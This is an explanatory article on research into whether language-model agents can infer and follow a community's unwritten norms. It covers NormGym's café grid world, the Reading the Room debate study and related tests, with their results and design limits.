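The two accounts also lead to different environments. Under Hadfield and Weingast's model, a designer might add an authority that announces rules and make sure that enforcing them is worthwhile. Under the theory of appropriateness, a designer might give agents a history so that they have precedents to follow. The theory also covers both explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, and implicit ones, such as how close to stand to a stranger. People can't put implicit norms into words, though they notice at once when someone gets them wrong, so an environment with only announced rules would leave them out.

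An experiment with language-model agents could compare the two ideas by changing payoffs and precedents separately. In one version of the village, punishing would start to reduce the punisher's payoff sharply after a long history in which everyone punished offenders. In another, it would reduce the payoff only slightly, but the agents would have no record of anyone having done it. If the first village stops punishing and the second starts, payoffs matter more. The opposite result would favour precedent, provided the prompts don't describe what good villagers do.

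## Can agents learn the norms of a community they enter?

Most communities enforce many rules they never write down, so a newcomer has to work them out from what members do and object to. Two studies from October and November 2026, both co-written by Gillian Hadfield, tested whether language models can do this by having a model join an established group that follows a hidden norm. In the later study, the best model both completed its task and followed the norm in just over half of its attempts.

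### What a fair test requires

Testing whether a model can learn a community's norms requires a norm that it couldn't have learned beforehand. If a model joins the back of a straight line in a café and waits, it may just be repeating what its training data said about queues. A queue that zigzags away from the counter would be a better test. Silly rules are useful here because nothing else in the situation suggests them.

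Another option is to use natural norms and remove the ones that models follow by default. Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026), in *LoSoNA*, did this for a test set of group-chat scenarios. They asked a model to answer the last message in each chat without showing it how the group usually behaves, and dropped every scenario in which the reply already fitted the group's norm.

The newcomer must also be physically able to break the norm. If a wall blocks the forbidden door, the newcomer learns only about the building's layout, not about the community's norms. Somebody must also visibly react to violations. If everyone in the café leaves by the left door and nobody ever objects, the newcomer can't tell whether the right door is off limits or just less convenient.

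Finally, the task has to conflict with the norm. Suppose the norm forbids leaving by the bottom door. A newcomer seated beside the left door will probably obey without having learned anything, so the test should seat it beside the bottom door, where it will break the norm unless it has learned it. The score has to require finishing the task as well as obeying the norm, because a newcomer that never gets up also never breaks the norm.

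### NormGym: 50 hidden norms

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a grid world that meets these conditions. A newcomer enters a café where there are five to nine other agents. It has to reach a goal, such as the counter or a seat, and then leave. It earns 10 points for reaching the goal and 10 for leaving, but loses 20 for breaking the norm, so one violation cancels the reward for the whole task. When any agent breaks the norm, a red cross that all agents can see appears on it for one time step.

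| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue zigzags away from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Agents in orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom and blue by the right |

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. The other agents follow scripts that obey the norm, except for one that ignores it so that the newcomer can observe violations. At every step, the model writes down its best guess at the norm. Li and colleagues then freeze the last guess and run six test episodes for each norm, three in the café with new starting positions and goals, and three in another building, such as a bank or a library. An episode is a joint success if the newcomer completes the task without violating the norm. A planner that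 took the shortest route and ignored the norm completed every task but broke the norm at least once in every episode, so it had no joint successes.

| Agent | Joint success in the café | Joint success elsewhere | Task completion in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Four smaller open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% | 3.0–49.7% |
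| DQN (two versions) | 8.0% and 12.7% | 2.0% for both | 10.7% and 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

The last row gives the most useful comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score when the norm was provided, so its main difficulty was identifying the norm. The smaller models' scores are less informative about norms because these models often failed at the task itself.

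The models also had different strengths. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.7% of café episodes with coordination norms, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on allocation norms, with 48.5% to 30.3%. A benchmark with only one family of norms could have reversed their ranking. Stronger models are already available, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, which played OpenHarvest, but nobody seems to have published NormGym scores for them by early December 2026.

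Li and colleagues also report 88.0% for humans, which means that at least one person succeeded on 22 of the 25 norms. Fifty people each tried two norms, or about four people per norm, and the researchers kept only the best performance on each. If each person had a 41% chance of success on every norm, at least one of four would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.59⁴). But the average person's success rate could be as high as 88%, if 22 norms were easy for everyone and the other three impossible. The result therefore doesn't show whether a typical person would beat Claude Opus 5.

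### Why the DQN agents stood still

DQN is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will lead to. Li and colleagues trained a separate DQN agent on each norm for a million steps, 5,000 times as many as the language models had. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the two agents completed 100% and 98.3% of the task in the café, but usually broke the norm while doing it. With the penalties, they waited on more than half of their steps, and in about a fifth of the test episodes they waited the whole time.

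The AI Economist avoided a similar problem by raising labour costs gradually. Li and colleagues instead rewarded the DQN agents for each step towards their goal. This raised task completion to 39.0% and 54.7%, but joint success hardly changed for one version (from 8.0% to 8.7%) and fell for the other (from 12.7% to 7.3%). They trained each agent only once per setting and did not try phasing in the penalties, so the results don't rule out learning from scratch here.

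### Learning from one's own violations

Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to rate how close each model's guesses came to the true norm. Human raters checked a sample of these ratings and agreed with about 70% of them. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking norms and receiving penalties. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after seeing others obey.

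In one NormGym episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly treated moving within six squares of someone from another group as forbidden. It observed other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but kept the rule until one of its own moves brought a red cross. Every violation in NormGym brings a red cross, so a single unpunished move should have been enough to reject the rule. Oldenburg and Tan's Bayesian newcomer, by contrast, learned most of its community's rules just by observing others, though it started with a list of possible rules that included the correct ones.

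A newcomer that learns only from its own violations has to offend people to learn. NormGym's main score leaves out these early violations because it counts only those in the test episodes. Sanction regret, the measure in the formal definition of normative competence, could also include violations from the learning period.

The prompts may have caused part of this pattern. When the newcomer breaks the norm, the program sends it a text notice and records the violation in its memory. A cross on another agent appears only in that step's picture. The memory templates list the other agents' past positions but not their crosses, so the model loses this information unless it notices the cross and writes it down. Recording every agent's violations in the same way would show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves. It wouldn't explain the 173 moves, though, because those brought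 no crosses.

### Can training help?

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Of the several training exercises they tried, the most successful combination had the model choose permitted actions for itself and judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. Joint success on the unfamiliar norms rose from 0 to 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes).

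The model learned the exercises well. On norms held out of training, its accuracy at judging moves rose from 53.4% to 83.6%, and its accuracy at choosing actions rose from 26.0% to 56.9%. But these skills carried over only weakly to a full visit to the café, and its guesses still barely changed after it watched others. Some of the seven successes may also reflect better navigation, since task completion rose from 23.5% to 44.1%. The held-out norms were variants of those in training, such as a different zigzag queue, so even this modest gain doesn't show that the model could learn an entirely new kind of norm.

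### Reading the Room: a norm for joining a debate

The earlier study, *Reading the Room*, uses exclusion instead of the red cross. Two agents running on GPT-5 Nano debate hard multiple-choice questions over several rounds. The newcomer runs on Gemma 3 4B, a small model that answers more questions correctly when it can read the others' reasoning. The norm governs how messages are written and may require a star symbol, fewer than 30 words, or the invented word "drendal" in place of "and". If the newcomer's last message broke the norm, the others reply only "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often over the course of the 50 questions.

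In the baseline condition, the newcomer gets a record of its last ten debates and no other help. It seldom followed the norm, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model, and it answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. The researchers then added normative modules, which edit the newcomer's messages before it sends them. They tried four designs:

| Module | How it works |
|---|---|
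| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to match patterns in the members' past conversations |
| Infer + Edit | Writes down a rule based on those conversations, then edits the message to fit it |
| Contrastive | Infers the rule by comparing members' messages with newcomer messages that the group refused |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes the norm is, then combines the estimates into a rule |

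Of the four designs, Direct Edit worked best, with its messages following the norm 61% of the time on average. The model mattered just as much as the design. Averaged over the four designs, Gemma 4 31B followed the norm 69% of the time, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 Nano. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma but only 6% with Qwen.

The researchers conclude from the baseline's failure that models need a dedicated component for learning norms. But the baseline newcomer's instructions never mention a norm. It is told only to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others are unwilling to engage, whereas the modules are told to look for a hidden rule or at least for a match with the group's patterns.

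Winiarek and colleagues found that such a hint can be enough for some models. When they told models that a repeated local pattern or norm might be relevant, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose by 47 percentage points to 84.2%, and Claude Fable 5's rose by 34 points to 81.6%, both without a module. The hint hardly changed GPT-5.5's score and lowered Mistral Medium 3.1's, and the test has only 38 scenarios. Even so, *Reading the Room* would need a baseline with the same hint to show that the modules' structure is what helps.

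Some norms are also hard to follow even for a model that knows them. On average, the newcomer succeeded 61% of the time at simple insertions, such as adding a symbol, but only 17% of the time at using a word an exact number of times. The second figure may partly reflect trouble with counting. The Contrastive module also had conflicting instructions. Its editing prompt requires plain text "with no special characters", but about a third of the norms call for a symbol or an emoji. This conflict may explain some of the module's zero scores.

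### Copying habits that nobody enforces

The researchers then gave individual members habits, such as using the word "velmish", that the others did not require. A competent newcomer could rule these habits out, because members who lack a habit still take part in the debate. But newcomers that followed the norm more often also copied more of the irrelevant habits, and many copied them more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning symbol. The module identified the symbol, but its rule also required a star and the words "side" and "velmish".

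Copying is a reasonable precaution when it has no downside, since an agent that leaves out the wrong feature is excluded. Direct Edit's instructions also call for copying. The researchers therefore gave it a downside by limiting messages to 200 words and giving members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. According to *Reading the Room*, young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. The models, however, kept copying and ran out of space. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the three, both correct answers and norm-following fell by more than half.

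The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which both look for what the group refuses, copied less than Infer + Edit, so attention to sanctions seems to help, but not enough.

### Did GPT-5.6 Sol avoid the same mistake?

Li and colleagues ran a similar check and got a more encouraging result. For eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly, they gave all the background agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The habit was leaving by the same door for procedure norms and pausing after every move for the others. The model never named the habit as the norm, and it kept its perfect score on six of the eight.

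It did worse on the other two, both of which forbade using a door. In one, it missed the rule about the door and decided that the pauses were a way of queueing and giving way. The habit led it to invent a different norm, though it didn't mistake the habit itself for the norm.

Several differences between the studies could explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did better:

| | *Reading the Room* | NormGym's check |
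|---|---|---|
| Model that looks for the norm | GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Instructions | Depend on the module, and may only ask for matching patterns | Find the norm, and treat a red cross as a violation |
| Sanction | The group ignores a whole message | A cross marks one move |
| Who has the irrelevant habit | Individual members | Every background agent |
| Evidence of copying | Any use of the habit | The model's stated norm and its joint success |

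The sanctions probably matter a great deal. If the group ignores a message that lacks a star, a lightning symbol and the word "velmish", the sender can't tell which omission was the reason. In the café, a newcomer that moves twice in a row and gets no cross knows at once that the pause isn't required. The difference in the fourth row can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage. It should have the opposite effect, because a habit that every agent shares should be harder to tell from a norm than one agent's quirk.

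The last row makes the results look more different than they are. A newcomer that copied the pauses could still score a joint success if it finished within 100 steps. For the procedure norms, the task specifies the door the newcomer must use, so a newcomer that copied the others' choice of exit would fail. The six perfect scores therefore show that the habit didn't stop the model from learning the norm, but the model may still have copied the habit. GPT-5.6 Sol had already done perfectly on all eight norms, so the check doesn't cover the norms it found hard.

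The beliefs models wrote down in NormGym's main experiment look more like those in *Reading the Room*. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% had no basis in the real norm. It correctly described a queue that bends left, for example, but added an exit route and several no-go areas. Extra rules like these do little harm in a café where the newcomer can walk around the imagined no-go areas. Under a strict word limit, they might have made the model fail the task.

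Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the normative module in the debate, with the same instructions as the smaller models, would help separate the effect of the model from that of the design.

### Stating the norms instead

If models follow norms well once they know them, developers could study a community and write its norms into the prompt. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* for a game between a pedestrian and a driver at a crossing. Whoever crosses first earns 50 points, players lose points for changing speed, and both lose heavily if they collide.

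The researchers recorded 3,456 crossings by 96 people and compared the smooth ones with the failures. In smooth crossings, the outcome was clear early, one side claimed priority while the other yielded, and the side with the better position or speed usually went first. The researchers wrote these principles into the prompts of five language models. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the researchers trained small, fast policies to copy the decisions of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and had the policies play against people.

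With the principles, the two players' total score was nearly four times as high as without them, and 43% higher than when two people played. Much of this gain came from avoiding collisions, however. The total was only 12% higher with the principles than with a prompt that simply put safety first.

Here the researchers learned the principles, and the models only applied them. This fits GPT-5.6 Sol's 90.7% when it was told the norm. Yang and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate the recorded crossings, and none did as well as the policy with stated principles. Networks trained only on the best crossings did worse than those also trained on poorer ones, because their data didn't show how to recover from a bad start. These results are weak evidence about language models, which can reason about what they observe. The game also has no sanctions, so its principles resemble the convention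 of driving on one side of the road more than a rule that a group enforces.

Writing norms into a prompt also requires someone to find them first. A developer can do that for road crossings, but not for every office and group chat an agent might join.

### What these communities leave out

Neither test changes the norm while the newcomer is learning it. Norms in real communities change, and a model whose beliefs settle after 50 steps might be slow to detect a change. A dropped rule is especially hard to detect for a newcomer that learns only from its own violations. If it obeys a ban on using the left door, it never tries the door, so it never finds out that the ban has ended. It would have to notice that others now use the door without a penalty, and models in NormGym mostly ignored that kind of evidence. A designer could test this by lifting a ban halfway through the 200 steps and measuring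 how long the newcomer keeps obeying it.

Sanctions in both tests are also prompt and certain, whereas people often let violations pass. Language models seem to underestimate how often this happens. Világgazdaság's *Harctérre küldenénk az AI-t, de egyelőre még az emberi viselkedés alapvető mintázatait* (2026) describes a study in which six models and a group of people predicted reactions to 450 violations. All six models predicted disapproval, confrontation or gossip more often than the people did, especially where the people predicted no reaction.

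This bias could make a newcomer break rules. Suppose it thinks an act is equally likely to be forbidden or allowed, and then sees three people do it without any reaction. If members react to only 20% of violations, there is still a 34% chance that the act is forbidden, assuming people do it equally often whether or not it is forbidden. A newcomer that expects a reaction to 60% of violations would put the chance at 6% and go ahead.

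Sanctions can also be hard to recognise. In *SCENE* (2026), another test set in group chats, scripted characters respond to the newcomer's mistakes, and the newcomer has to work out whether the group has accepted what it did. A joke or a change of subject may be a sanction or just ordinary conversation.

The scripted neighbours don't adapt either: they don't become stricter with a repeat offender, go easier on a beginner or start breaking the norm because the newcomer got away with it. In NormGym, the newcomer can only move or wait, so it can't penalise anyone. Hadfield's definition of normative competence includes enforcing a community's norms as well as obeying them, and neither test measures enforcement. The café's newcomer also can't ask another customer where the queue starts, which is probably what a person would do first. If questions were allowed but took a few steps, a designer could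 test how well models choose between asking, watching and risking a mistake.
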